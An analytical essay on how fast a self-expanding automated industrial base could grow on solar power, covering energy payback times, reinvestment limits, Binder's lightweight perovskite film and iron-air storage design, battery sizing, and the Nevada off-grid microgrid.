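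The payback time for a base in a sunny place can be roughly bounded. The European rooftop system in the newer edition of Frischknecht's fact sheet generates 976 kWh a year per kilowatt, a capacity factor of only 11 percent, according to pv magazine India's *IEA PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment* (2024). If the 1.2 years rests on a similar yield, a site with a 25 percent capacity factor would cut it to a little over 0.5 years, provided the factories use only electricity. If they used only fuel, and the base replaced all of it with electricity one for one, the payback time would be about 1.3 years.

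The true figure should lie in between, and Binder's estimate of about a year for today's silicon panels in large solar farms is near the middle. His 1.57-year figure is longer, perhaps because dollar-based accounting covers more. For example, the IEA PVPS guidelines exclude administration, marketing and research. They also exclude storage, because they treat the variability of sunshine as a grid issue. A base that needs power at night would have to count the energy used to make its batteries.

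Ignoring any delays, a base that uses half of its electricity to make new solar panels doubles its solar capacity every 8 to 27 months if the panels' energy payback time is 0.5 to 1.6 years.

### Solar breeders and energy cannibalism

In 1977 Solarex, an American panel maker, studied for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory whether a factory could make solar panels using only power from its own panels. Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues (1977), in *Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays*, called such a factory a solar breeder. Lindmayer (1977), in *Solar breeder*, put the energy payback time of a typical panel at 6.4 years, or 3.8 under favourable conditions. At 6.4 years, even a factory that kept every panel it made would have taken more than four years to double.

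The Solarex team counted the energy a breeder takes from society as a debt. The debt starts with the energy used to make its first panels and grows whenever the breeder buys materials or equipment made elsewhere. The energy from the panels it sells reduces the debt. The team calculated that a factory that makes everything in-house and sells all of its panels clears the debt after about 1.4 payback times, and that a factory that buys materials takes longer.

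D. P. Grimmer wrote a 1981 paper on solar energy breeders. Gusdorf (1992), in *Energy paybacks and renewable breeders*, reviewed the mathematics, found problems with earlier equations and argued for building a demonstration breeder.

By then, and even more so in the 2000s, people worried about the climate also had a reason to care about growth rates. The engineer Joshua Pearce used the term "energy cannibalism" in a 2009 conference paper for what happens when an energy industry grows so fast that it consumes the output of its own plants. According to No Tech Magazine's summary, *Energy cannibalism* (2012), the industry must grow more slowly than the inverse of its payback time to reduce emissions. This limit is the growth formula with f = 1.

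Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, found that a fleet of power plants produces no net energy when it grows at a critical rate, and the most net energy when it grows at a slower, optimum rate. A fleet that grows too fast can look like an energy sink even though each plant in it has a good payback time.

The best growth rate depends on when the energy is needed. If the fleet grows at a constant rate r and the energy payback time is T, the surplus left for other uses at a given time is the fleet's output multiplied by (1 − rT). Suppose T is one year and the goal is to have the most surplus power five years from now. The best growth rate is then 1/T − 1/5, or 0.8 per year, which gives a surplus of about 11 times the starting fleet's output. A growth rate of 0.5 gives only about six times, and a growth rate of 1 gives nothing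 because all of the output goes into making more panels. So a base that can wait for surplus power should put most of its electricity into panels early on and build factories later.

The global solar industry has exceeded the critical rate. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University estimated how much energy the industry used to make and install panels and compared it with what all installed panels generated. According to Stanford's account of the study, *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013), the industry used 75 percent more energy than it produced around 2008, so f was 1.75. Dale and Benson thought the industry had probably become a net energy producer in 2012, and they expected its cumulative output to catch up with its cumulative energy use between 2015 and 2020.

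Low-tech Magazine (2015) argued that the solar industry's cumulative energy balance was still negative. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dale and Benson, since an industry can produce an energy surplus each year and still not have made up its earlier deficits.

Dale and Benson also projected that if the industry kept growing as fast as before, solar would supply about 10 percent of the world's electricity by 2020. If the energy payback time stayed the same, making new panels would use about 9 percent of the world's electricity, or about 90 percent of solar output. If the energy needed per panel kept falling at its historical rate, making new panels would use less than 2 percent, or under 20 percent of solar output.

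In a later article in Wind Systems, a trade magazine, the Stanford group called this share the "fractional re-investment". It depends on the energy required for new capacity, the industry's growth rate and how much electricity each unit of capacity generates, which is equivalent to f = rT.

Philipps and Warmuth report that the solar market has recently grown by about 27 percent a year. If the stock of panels grows at that rate and the energy payback time is one year, the industry uses roughly a quarter of its panels' output to make new ones. A base that doubled every year would grow almost three times as fast.

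The solar industry could run an energy deficit for years because other power stations, mostly coal-fired, supplied the missing energy. A closed base has no outside supply, so its f can't be more than 1.

### When solar energy can fuel growth by itself

Binder's model shows how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Derek Lemoine's *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (2025) examines when energy alone, without new technology, can keep output per person growing in an economy where people also consume. It compares biomass, coal, oil and solar, and finds that only solar can do this. Land limits biomass, and coal and oil can at best keep output per person constant. Solar panels are manufactured goods, so an economy can in principle use energy to make more of them without limit.

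Whether it does so depends partly on how far energy can replace the other things that go into a panel. If panels need a fairly fixed mix of labour, machines and energy, extra electricity doesn't help much without extra workers. Energy then lets output keep up with the population at best, and if the panels yield too little, the economy shrinks. If energy can easily take the place of labour and machines, and the panels are productive enough, electricity becomes the main input to panel making. Energy production then grows according to a simple equation, which in the notation used here is:

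r = f / T − λ

This formula adds one term to the earlier one, the depreciation rate λ, which is the share of panels that wear out each year. For panels that last 20 years, λ is around 0.05, so it lowers a growth rate of 1 to about 0.95.

What Lemoine calls "energy-fueled growth" requires roughly that 1/T, where T is the energy payback time in years, exceed the depreciation rate plus the rate at which people discount the future. The discount rate matters because impatient people use more of the electricity now and reinvest less of it. With a payback time of a year, 1/T is 1, while ordinary depreciation and discount rates add up to perhaps 0.1, so today's panels would easily meet this condition. Growth of this kind also requires that energy can replace labour and machines, which is harder to satisfy.

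In another version of the model, robots remove that requirement. Robots and energy make both the solar panels and more robots, so the economy can grow on solar energy even if neither input easily replaces the other. The panels must still exceed a productivity threshold, which is lower when robots are easier to build and last longer. Robots and panels must also grow at the same rate in the long run, because a shortage of either would limit production of both.

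Lemoine's model is fairly close to a self-expanding manufacturing base, but much simpler. Its robots need only energy and other robots, so mines, chip plants and machine tools don't limit their growth. His calibration was still in progress in the December 2025 version. Growth in the simulations is modest: in the version without robots, output per person rises by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year. One reason is that human workers still make the final goods, and their number can't grow as fast as the energy supply. A base run by robots wouldn't have this limit, but it would need all the other industries in Binder's tables.

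In the May 2025 version of the paper, Lemoine also argues that economies may have needed coal and oil first to become rich enough to pay the high cost of learning to make solar panels.

### Buying panels from outside

A base today could skip that stage by buying its panels. According to pv magazine's *Frameless glass-glass solar modules made in Europe have the best CO2 footprint* (2021), China made 96 percent of the world's wafers and 71 percent of its finished panels in 2019. Most of the energy used to make an imported panel came from power stations on another grid.

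Golden reports that installation and the parts outside the solar cells, such as wiring and inverters, make up 13 percent of a system's energy inputs. If the base buys the panels and does the rest itself, its own payback time falls from a year to about seven weeks, and the ceiling on growth rises to 7.7 a year, or a doubling every five weeks. Energy would then no longer be the limit, because in Binder's model the machine-making industries hold growth to about 1.5 a year even when energy is free.

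Buying complete solar systems instead of making them would also cut the power the 100,000-tonne base needs to double in a year from 300 MW to 91 MW. Alternatively, the base could import only wafers or cells and make the glass, frames and finished panels itself. If the wafer's share of the energy used to make a panel is about the same as its share of the panel's climate impact, buying wafers would cut a one-year payback time to about 0.6 years.

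To stay above the ceiling, though, the base would have to keep doubling its purchases. At a sunny site with a 25 percent capacity factor, 91 MW of average power takes about 364 MW of panels, ignoring storage. The world had more than 2,000 GW of solar installed in 2024, and growth of 27 percent a year implies a market of over 500 GW. If the base bought 364 MW in its first year and doubled the amount every year, its purchases would exceed that entire market after eleven doublings. Long before then, suppliers would have to build new factories for this one customer, and something would have to supply the energy to build those factories and make their panels.

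A fixed source of outside energy adds less to the growth rate as the base expands. Suppose the base has a 100 MW gas plant and uses all of its output to make panels. If the panels have an energy payback time of one year, this adds 100 MW of average solar output every year. In the first year, that would more than double the supply of a base that starts with 90 MW, but it would add only about 3 percent a year to a base with 3,000 MW.

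A large initial purchase of panels gives the base a lasting lead. If it buys eight times as many as it needs at first, and can build enough factories to use them, it is three doublings ahead of where it would have been. After that, it grows at the same rate as any other base that makes its own panels.

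## How far the payback time could fall

Manufacturers build today's solar panels to last 25 years or more, and much of the energy used to make a panel goes into making it last that long. In June 2026, in the fourth part of his series, Binder asked how short the payback time could get if engineers designed a solar power system to reproduce quickly instead. He estimates about ten days for a complete system with overnight storage and a 1,000 km power line, compared with roughly a year for today's panels. Nobody has built such a system. It uses known physics and mostly known industrial processes, but Binder allows for decades of engineering progress on the parts that don't work well enough yet.

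### A panel like plastic mulch

A panel's payback time is the energy needed to make a kilogram of it, divided by the power that kilogram delivers. Most of the materials in a panel take between 10 and 100 MJ per kilogram to make, so changing materials has a limited effect. The power per kilogram can rise far more, because a very thin panel can still absorb the sunlight.

A conventional panel weighs roughly 10 kg per square metre, mostly glass. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A panel that converts 25 percent of this, and loses a fifth of its output to dust, heat and wiring, delivers 40 watts per square metre, or about 4 watts per kilogram. Binder's panel delivers as much power per square metre but weighs 100 grams per square metre, so it delivers 400 watts per kilogram.

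The panel is a plastic film that a machine rolls out over the ground and fastens with steel staples. Binder compares it to the plastic mulch farmers lay over fields. Two layers of perovskite inside the film generate the electricity. The perovskites here are crystals made with lead, iodine and caesium. They absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough, while a silicon wafer is over a hundred micrometres thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared light.

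| Part of the film, per square metre | Weight (g) | Energy to make it (MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets and the plastic that binds the layers | 68 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide barriers against moisture | 6 | 1.20 |
| Two perovskite layers | 5 | 0.29 |
| Steel staples | 11 | 0.14 |
| Other layers, and joining them together | 10 | 0.55 |
| Total | 100 | 4.08 |

At 40 watts, the film generates 4.08 MJ in a little over a day. Copper cables and a converter, which raises the voltage, add 1.9 MJ per square metre and bring the payback time to 1.7 days. A converter built today would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a fast-doubling base, so Binder uses ordinary silicon, which requires a magnetic core 2.7 times heavier.

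The film can be this light because it only has to last a year. Ordinary buyers want the glass, frame and steel mounts that protect a conventional panel through decades of hail and wind. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* that low interest rates favour long-lasting equipment. At 5 percent interest, a dollar's worth of electricity in twenty years is worth 38 cents today, so a long life is worth paying for. When a base doubles every month, the panels it lays today will make up less than a thousandth of its fleet after a year, so it hardly matters whether they still work. Forethought's July 2026 podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, also covers the preference for cheap, disposable infrastructure.

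Short-lived panels also make sense for a base that grows more slowly. If a base doubles from 100 MW to 200 MW in a year and all of its old panels wear out in that time, it has to build 200 MW of new supply instead of 100 MW. With a payback time of 1.7 days, this takes about 1 MW-year of energy. Adding 100 MW of silicon panels with a one-year payback time would take 100 MW-years.

### Storage and power lines

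The film generates nothing at night, so Binder chooses iron-air batteries for storage. They release electricity by turning iron into rust and store it by turning the rust back into iron. Each megajoule of storage needs about half a kilogram of iron ore, which is almost free, and takes 3.8 MJ to make. The largest part of that energy goes into the first charge. The iron in the ore is more strongly oxidised than the iron in the rust that forms in normal use, so the first charge has to supply three electrons per iron atom. Later charges supply two, and the energy spent on the third is never recovered.

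Iron-air batteries return only about 55 percent of the electricity they take in, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion, but lithium-ion batteries need around ten times as much material per unit of energy stored. Binder thinks a system built to reproduce quickly is better off using iron-air and laying about 35 percent more film to make up for the lost electricity. With roughly 12 hours of storage, a system next to its factories has a payback time of 4.3 days.

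Moving the power 1,000 km raises the payback time to 10.4 days. Binder's line uses bare aluminium cable on steel towers, and the towers weigh over four times as much as the cable. Without storage, a line of the same length would bring the payback time to 12.3 days. It would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium to keep its losses the same, because solar power peaks at noon and cable losses grow with the square of the current.

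A long transmission line makes sense for a national economy, which has cities and ore deposits far from its deserts. A small base could put its factories beside the panels, so the 4.3-day figure would apply. Supplying the 91 MW that the 100,000-tonne base needs would take about 3 square kilometres of film, weighing about 300 tonnes, and about 2,500 tonnes of batteries.

### From payback time to doubling time

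By the growth formula, a power supply with a payback time of 10.4 days would double every 7 days if it used all of its electricity to copy itself. Binder then makes three corrections, which together raise the doubling time to more than 14 days.

The base has to spend energy on new panels before they produce any. If all the factories are on one site and nothing waits in a warehouse, the average delay is 2.4 days. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but these metals account for only about 4 percent of the energy. The base spends most of the energy a day or two before the panels first produce power, partly because a field that robots finish at sunset has to wait for sunrise. The delay raises the doubling time to almost 9 days.

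The second correction is to count the energy used to build the factories. Binder lists 36 industrial processes that the system needs and estimates the breakeven time of the plant for each. For example, an aluminium smelting cell built to last a year takes 2.6 terajoules to make, mostly for its carbon blocks and steel shell. It produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 terajoules, so its breakeven time is 16 days.

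At a growth rate of r per day, each process adds its own direct energy multiplied by (1 + r × breakeven time). Aluminium smelting accounts for 3 of the 10.4 days, so its plants add 3 × 16 × r, or a little under 50r. Over all 36 processes the plants add 154r, and the growth rate has to satisfy

r = 1 / (10.4 + 154r)

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day. At that rate, the factories add 8 days to the payback time, raising it to almost 19 days, and the power supply doubles every 13 days.

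The last delay is the time needed to build the factories. Most plants would take two to three weeks. The hottest ones would take up to five, because operators have to heat a furnace lining slowly or it cracks. With construction and supply delays included, the doubling time is 16 days.

| Design | Payback time (days) | Doubling time from payback alone (days) | With supply delays (days) | With factories, no delays (days) | With factories and all delays (days) |
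|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 13 | 16 |

The corrections matter most for the simplest system. Its payback time is one-sixth that of the system with storage and a long line, but its doubling time is more than half as long, because factories and delays account for most of it. The base also needs more factories, because without storage they can run only in daylight.

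All these figures assume that materials move between factories without delay. If every step in the chain added twelve days of transport and waiting, the doubling time would still be a month or less.

Better chemistry could shorten the payback time further. If every process reached its thermodynamic minimum, which real plants can't do, the system with storage and a long transmission line would have a payback time of 3.4 days. Binder thinks even nanotechnology would need weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country. If tiny machines used the power where they collected it, he can't rule out doubling in several days.

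### How much depends on an AI model's estimates

Many of these numbers come from AI models. Binder developed the design with help from Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the weight of the lightest workable version of each plant and its build time. He warns readers not to take the precise figures too seriously. He defends a payback time of around ten days on the grounds that the energy is spread over many materials and parts, so no single mistake matters much. That argument holds if the mistakes are independent, but not if the model tends to leave things out, and parts lists for machines that nobody has built tend to be too short.

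The plants are easier to check than the film because similar plants already exist. Binder compares the ten that matter most with the matching industries in the 2017 US tables. Most of his plants are one to six times lighter than today's, and two are heavier. The trucks for the last stage of delivery show a much larger difference. Their breakeven time is nineteen times shorter than the trucking industry's because they run around the clock.

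He also replaces all the model's plant estimates with data from the US economy. He values the system's materials at 2017 prices and assumes that the factories and their suppliers use as much equipment as real ones do. The power supply then doubles every 32 days instead of every 13, before any delays. The 32-day figure is probably the safer of the two, but it depends on the same list of materials, and no industry makes the film yet.

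### Whether the film would last

Readers of *The industrial explosion* disagreed about how far the payback time can fall. One cited a review's estimate of one to four years. This reader added that smelters and chip plants can't tolerate a long shutdown, so a solar-powered factory, including the storage it needs, would take years to copy itself. Another replied that there is "no hard physical reason" for the time to be a year rather than a day or two, since duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double that fast. The first reader mostly agreed, but expected the energy needed to make a panel to stop falling once panels became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

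A commenter called lorentz manifold thought that estimates of several months to a year rested on very pessimistic assumptions, and that panels without the heavy glass would pay back much sooner. But they doubted the comparison with duckweed, which takes carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts from its surroundings and has no stem to support, while a factory has to break up rock to get at the small part it wants.

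The windstorm is the more serious problem. Binder allows 11 grams of steel staples per square metre to hold the film down. Farm mulch stays in place for a season, but farmers usually bury its edges, and tears matter more in solar film because they let water into the cells. A storm could also destroy much of the fleet in one night, whereas ordinary wear is spread over the year.

If a sturdier panel needed a 2 mm sheet of glass over every square metre after all, each square metre of glass would weigh 5 kg and take roughly 75 MJ to make, eighteen times as much as the film. By a rough calculation, the payback time for the on-site system with storage would then rise from 4.3 days to about 33, not counting frames or mounts. That is much longer than Binder's figure but still about eleven times shorter than the payback time of today's panels.

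Moisture and ultraviolet light also break down the perovskites themselves. The glass of a conventional panel blocks water far better than plastic does, so Binder's film relies on aluminium oxide barriers about a micrometre thick. Makers of flexible electronics build up such barriers slowly, one layer of atoms at a time, but Binder assumes a faster process.

Replacing equipment that failed early would take little energy. If the on-site system with storage lasted only three months, a base that doubled every year would have to replace the whole field about four times a year, using around 5 percent of its electricity. If the base doubled every 16 days, only 2 percent of the panels would be more than three months old. The robots would have more film to lay, but the payback time is so short that the argument doesn't depend mainly on durability.

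The same is true of the batteries. They need a catalyst made from iron, nitrogen and carbon, which researchers have run for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year. Binder calls this his biggest open assumption about storage. Simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55 to about 50 percent, so the base would need somewhat more film.

Manufacturing is further behind. The British company Oxford PV made its first commercial shipment of perovskite panels in September 2024, and in 2025 Chinese manufacturers opened the first factories designed to make about a gigawatt a year. The world market for all solar panels is over 500 GW a year. These perovskite products are glass panels, and Oxford PV puts its perovskite on top of a silicon cell, so they still contain much of the material that Binder's design leaves out. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have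 reached an efficiency of 28 percent. Full-size panels are less efficient and would probably reach 22 to 25 percent. Binder uses 25 percent.

### Iodine and caesium

The film uses little of any scarce element, but a very large fleet would still exhaust the known reserves of some. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW, a million megawatts). Based on Binder's figures, caesium would run out at about 60 TW, iodine at about 70 TW, tin at roughly 500 TW and copper at about 1,100 TW.

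Seawater contains far more iodine than the reserves, although extracting it would cost more. Mining more caesium would be harder, but only the perovskite needs it, and Binder expects that chemists could find a version without it. A base that started at 100 MW would have to double 19 times to reach 60 TW.

The rate of mining would matter much sooner. The design needs about 90 tonnes of iodine per gigawatt, and the world's mines produce roughly 30,000 tonnes a year, enough for some 330 GW. A base that built 200 MW in its first year and doubled its annual output every year would need all the iodine mined worldwide after eleven doublings.

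### Machines, mines and buyers

Cheap power would speed up growth less than a 16-day doubling time suggests. With today's production methods, the industries that make machines would keep the whole economy from doubling faster than every five or six months, even if energy were free. Binder doesn't expect mining and smelting to slow growth much, but he thinks vehicles, robots and chips might, and says they are harder to estimate from first principles. In August 2026, two months after publishing the film design, Binder's main result for an automated economy was still a doubling roughly every year.

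For a base that doubles every year, the film's main benefit is a smaller power supply. With a one-year payback time, the 100,000-tonne base needed about 300 MW in total, of which only 91 MW went to its factories and robots. With the on-site film and storage, replaced every year, it would need about 93 MW. Even with a payback time of two months, many times longer than Binder's figure, the total would be about 118 MW, so most of the saving would remain if his estimates were badly wrong.

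Mines are a harder obstacle to doubling in weeks. In the thread on *The industrial explosion*, a critic pointed out that a new mine takes about 1.8 years to plan and permit and 2.6 years to build, after a decade or more of exploration. Tom Davidson replied that robots could double every year while each three-year round of mine construction made the mines eight times bigger. That works for yearly doublings, but it requires putting more robots into mining. If the base doubled every 16 days, even a mine that took two months to build would have to be about fourteen times larger than the base needed when construction started.

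Other objections are economic. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked whether consumers could afford the products once robots had pushed down wages and demand for energy and raw materials had pushed up prices. A base that puts its output into its own growth doesn't need consumers, but it would have to pay the higher prices for whatever it bought. The person who posted Forethought's podcast with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This applies even more to the film, since somebody would first have to develop it and build an industry to make it. A base started today would have to run on silicon panels and batteries already on the market.

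## Batteries and running factories on sunlight

A factory that runs only on solar panels loses its power every evening. It can store part of the day's electricity in batteries, or stop its machines at dusk and restart them in the morning. Extra panels don't solve the problem, because they generate nothing at night. *Harnessing the Sun*, an online atlas that models solar power in 5,000 regions of the world, finds that without batteries even a twentyfold overbuild of panels supplies at most about 47 percent of a constant load.

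A factory that stops at dusk leaves its machines idle most of the time. Binder's growth rates assume that plants run around the clock. A base that ran its machines 40 percent of the time would need two and a half times as many for the same output. If machines limited its growth, it would take two and a half times as long to double. Batteries let machines run at night, but they take energy to make, so whether to use them depends on how many a factory needs.

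### Sizing a plant for 100 MW

Supplying a steady 1 kW on an average day in Las Vegas takes 5 kW of fixed solar panels and a 17 kWh battery, according to Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025). The panels average about 20 percent of their maximum output, so 5 kW of them generate roughly the 24 kWh that the load uses in a day. The battery could carry the full load for 17 hours, enough to cover the night and the weak sunlight around dawn and dusk.

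Ember, an energy think tank, finds that 6 kW of panels and 17 kWh of batteries supply 97 percent of a constant 1 kW in Las Vegas over a whole year, including cloudy days, and 99 percent in Muscat, Oman. In Birmingham, which is cloudier, the same system supplies only 62 percent. A plant in Las Vegas that draws a steady 100 MW would need 600 MW of panels and 1.7 GWh of batteries to reach the same 97 percent. At about 4 MWh per truckload, the batteries would fill about 425 trucks.

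The most optimistic case for running on solar alone comes from Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the synthetic fuel company Terraform Industries. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *China is killing the US on energy*, that 1 MW of computers in Texas could run 99.99 percent of the time on 10 MW of panels and 24 hours of storage. At a 25 percent capacity factor, 4 MW of panels would meet the load on average, and he multiplies that by 2.5 to get through bad winter weather.

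| For a steady 100 MW | 97 percent supply, Las Vegas | 99.99 percent supply, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Panels (MW) | 600 | 1,000 |
| Batteries (GWh) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Land at 4.17 acres per MW of panels (acres) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Land at 1 acre per MW of panels (acres) | 600 | 1,000 |

The two land figures differ by a factor of four. The larger one comes from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), which models off-grid power for data centres across the United States. Handmer allows one acre per megawatt of panels, or about 250 watts per square metre. A 25 percent efficient panel produces roughly that much in full sun, so his panels would have to cover all of the ground. Most solar farms leave gaps between rows so that the panels don't shade each other. With ordinary spacing, the Las Vegas plant needs 25 acres per megawatt of load,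 or about 10 square kilometres in all.

### The energy in the batteries

In 2014, the Stanford researchers Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson (2014), in *Can we afford storage?*, asked how much storage the wind and solar industries could build without using more electricity than they generated. They extended the earlier Stanford work on reinvestment by adding the energy used to make batteries, which they put at 153 kWh of electricity for each kWh of storage. They then worked out how much storage a panel needs:

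storage per watt of panel = s × k × (1 − k)

Here s is the number of hours the system must cover, and k is the capacity factor. The formula assumes that all the sunshine for the period arrives in one block at full strength. For 24 hours and the 11.5 percent capacity factor of solar panels at the time, it gives 2.4 watt-hours per watt.

Making a day's battery storage for each watt of solar panel took 0.37 kWh. Making the panel took 1.46 kWh per watt if it was multicrystalline silicon, the most common type then, and each watt generated about 1 kWh a year. A day's storage therefore lengthened the energy payback time from about 1.5 years to 1.8. Carbajales-Dale and colleagues concluded that the solar industry could add about 24 hours of storage before it used more energy than it generated. Makers of single-crystal panels could not add any without running a deficit, because their output was growing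 by 65 percent a year and their panels had an energy payback time of two years.

Onshore wind did much better, with an energy payback time of about four months. It could have doubled every year with three days of storage in underground compressed air or pumped water. A base on a windy site might therefore do better with turbines, although the study left out storage losses and the replacement of worn-out batteries.

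Batteries probably take less energy to make now. A current lithium iron phosphate system, the usual type for grid storage, weighs roughly 8 kg per kWh. If its materials average 30 MJ per kilogram, a figure between those for steel and aluminium, making them takes about 67 kWh per kWh of storage. Cell factories might use another 40 kWh, mainly to dry the electrodes and the air. The total is about 110 kWh per kWh of storage, which could easily be off by a third.

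To estimate the Las Vegas plant's energy payback time with storage, suppose that a kilowatt of panels there generates 1,800 kWh a year and takes 1,800 kWh to make. The panels alone then have a payback time of one year.

- The 600 MW of panels take 1,080 GWh to make.
- The 1.7 GWh of batteries take about 190 GWh.
- The plant delivers 97 percent of 100 MW, or 850 GWh a year.

The payback time is 1,270/850, or about 1.5 years. Batteries account for less than half of the increase. The rest comes from electricity that the panels generate but the factory never gets, because the batteries are full or lose some of it. With the 2014 figure for batteries, the payback time would be 1.6 years.

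By the growth formula, a base with a payback time of 1.5 years can't double in less than about 12 months, even if it puts all its electricity into new panels and batteries. At a doubling time of 17 months, the 100,000-tonne base would need about 260 MW in total, twice as much as with panels alone. If the panels had a payback time of half a year, the whole system would pay back in about 10 months, and batteries would matter more than wasted sunshine.

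These limits apply only to a base that makes its own panels and batteries. Binder's film design avoids them by using much lighter panels and iron-air batteries. Iron-air batteries are starting to reach the market, and in March 2026 the data centre developer Crusoe (2026) announced an agreement for 12 GWh of them.

### Which processes can stop

Some parts of a factory can stop at dusk without harm. Others would be wrecked.

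| Process | Can it stop overnight? | Effect of a power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, machining and welding | Yes | Work waits, and a few parts become scrap |
| Crushing and grinding ore | Yes | The next step lives off a stockpile |
| Melting steel scrap | Yes, between melts | A half-melted load cools and needs reheating |
| Aluminium smelting | For a few hours at most | Metal and molten salt freeze in the pots |
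| Polysilicon production | No | Silicon rods crack, and the reactor loses a batch that takes days to grow |
| Glass melting | No | Glass sets in the furnace and damages its lining |
| Chip production | No | The plant loses many of its unfinished wafers |

After the Texas blackouts of February 2021, Samsung's chip plant in Austin took more than a month to return to nearly normal output. Aluminium smelters are a little more flexible. Some can reduce their current for a while if they control heat loss from the pots, but a pot with no current freezes within hours, and restarting it is slow and costly.

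Whether a process that can stop each night should do so depends on how much machinery it needs for each megawatt it draws. The 100,000-tonne base starts its year drawing about 63 MW, and making its equipment takes around 675 GWh, or 10,700 MWh per megawatt of load. If the base ran only 40 percent of the time, making the extra equipment needed to recover the lost output would take another 16,000 MWh per megawatt. Making the batteries to keep it running, plus the extra megawatt of panels that cloudy days require, takes about 3,700 MWh per megawatt of load. The base as a whole should therefore store power and run through the night.

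Aluminium smelting is an exception. Binder's 38-day breakeven time means that a smelter takes only about 900 MWh per megawatt to build. Building extra smelters to make up for idle nights would take 1,400 MWh per megawatt, much less than building the batteries. Smelting is therefore one of the processes that would gain from stopping every evening, but the pots can't be operated that way. Machine shops could stop, but they gain most from batteries because they contain so much equipment for the power they use.

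Being able to shut down equipment is more useful in a cloudy week. With storage on the Las Vegas scale, a base that draws 91 MW would have about 550 MW of panels and 1.5 GWh of batteries. If everything but the aluminium pots, which use 24 MW, shut down, full batteries could keep the pots running for 64 hours without sun. If cloud cut the panels' output to a fifth of normal, they would still supply about 22 MW of the 24 MW the pots need.

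A base that makes its own panels would be able to shut down less of its equipment when there is little sun, because making polysilicon, crystals and glass takes a large share of the energy used to produce a panel and has to run without a break. It could avoid this by buying wafers and glass.

### The last few percent

Solar plants can provide nearly constant supply fairly cheaply, but the cost rises steeply as they approach 100 percent. *Harnessing the Sun* estimates that going from 95 to 99 percent of constant supply adds around $15 per MWh, or roughly 20 percent, and $30 or more in less sunny regions. Going from 99 to 100 percent can cost three or four times as much. The additional panels and batteries sit unused for most of the year.

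The cost of reliable solar electricity depends more on the worst stretch of weather than on average sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues compare two sites that both get about 5 kWh of sunlight per square metre per day. Electricity with 99 percent availability costs $0.21 per kWh in dry western Colorado and $0.61 in foggy northern California, because the Californian site has a much worse five-day spell. Their simulations use a typical year of weather, which leaves out the worst spells of a decade. Using real weather from 2010 to 2023 instead raised costs by around 4.5 percent.

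Far from the equator, winter makes it harder to run on solar power. *Firm-Dispatchable Power and its Requirement in a Power System* (2024) models how much solar and battery capacity whole regions would need to replace their remaining dependable power stations. South Africa would have to add solar capacity of about three times its peak demand, Texas nearly seven times and the United Kingdom nineteen times. Batteries are a poor way to move energy from summer to winter. According to *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025), storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns would save a 1 GW data centre $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone, but salt caverns exist only in certain places.

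High availability is worth paying for in data centres because their chips are so expensive. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of one chip at $2.40, while the chip and its share of the server draw less than a kilowatt, so an hour without power loses many times what the electricity would have cost. They estimate that going from 90 to 99 percent availability is worth the cost in every US climate zone except Seattle's, but that going to 99.9 percent isn't worth it in any zone. Handmer thinks data centres need 99.99 percent. He also points out that computers can use much less power while losing little output, which would help them through several days of weak sunlight in a row.

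The last few percent of running time are even less worthwhile for a self-expanding base. Going from the Las Vegas design to Handmer's adds 4 MW of panels and 7 MWh of batteries per megawatt of load, which take about 8,000 MWh to make, and increases running time by 3 percent. Making the factory and its power plant 3 percent larger would give the same output and take only about 700 MWh.

A small gas or diesel generator could also cover the gap. In *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, Baranko, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue for data centres that run on solar panels and batteries, with gas as backup. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) supports the idea, describes a typical mix as 90 percent solar and 10 percent gas, and calls it unproven. A base that used such a mix would depend on small fuel deliveries.

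### The Nevada microgrid and the price of off-grid solar

The best-known working example is in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe runs modular data centres on the campus of the battery recycler Redwood Materials. Solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric car batteries supply the power. This system was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, with about 40 hours of downtime. With the grid as backup, the computing service was available 99.9 percent of the time.

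The site had far more storage than an ordinary solar plant. According to Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center*, the load at launch was only about 1 MW, so full batteries could have run the site for more than two and a half days. The solar array covers 20 acres.

Holbrook and colleagues describe the site's 12 MW rating as the capacity of its panels, while ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* gives it as the output of its batteries. Battery output fits better, because 20 acres holds only about 5 MW of panels at normal spacing.

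The companies are now expanding the site's demand to 20 MW. At that load, 63 MWh would last about three hours. Unless they add many more panels and batteries, the grid will have to supply most of the electricity, and the 99.2 percent figure is weak evidence of how a larger off-grid site would perform.

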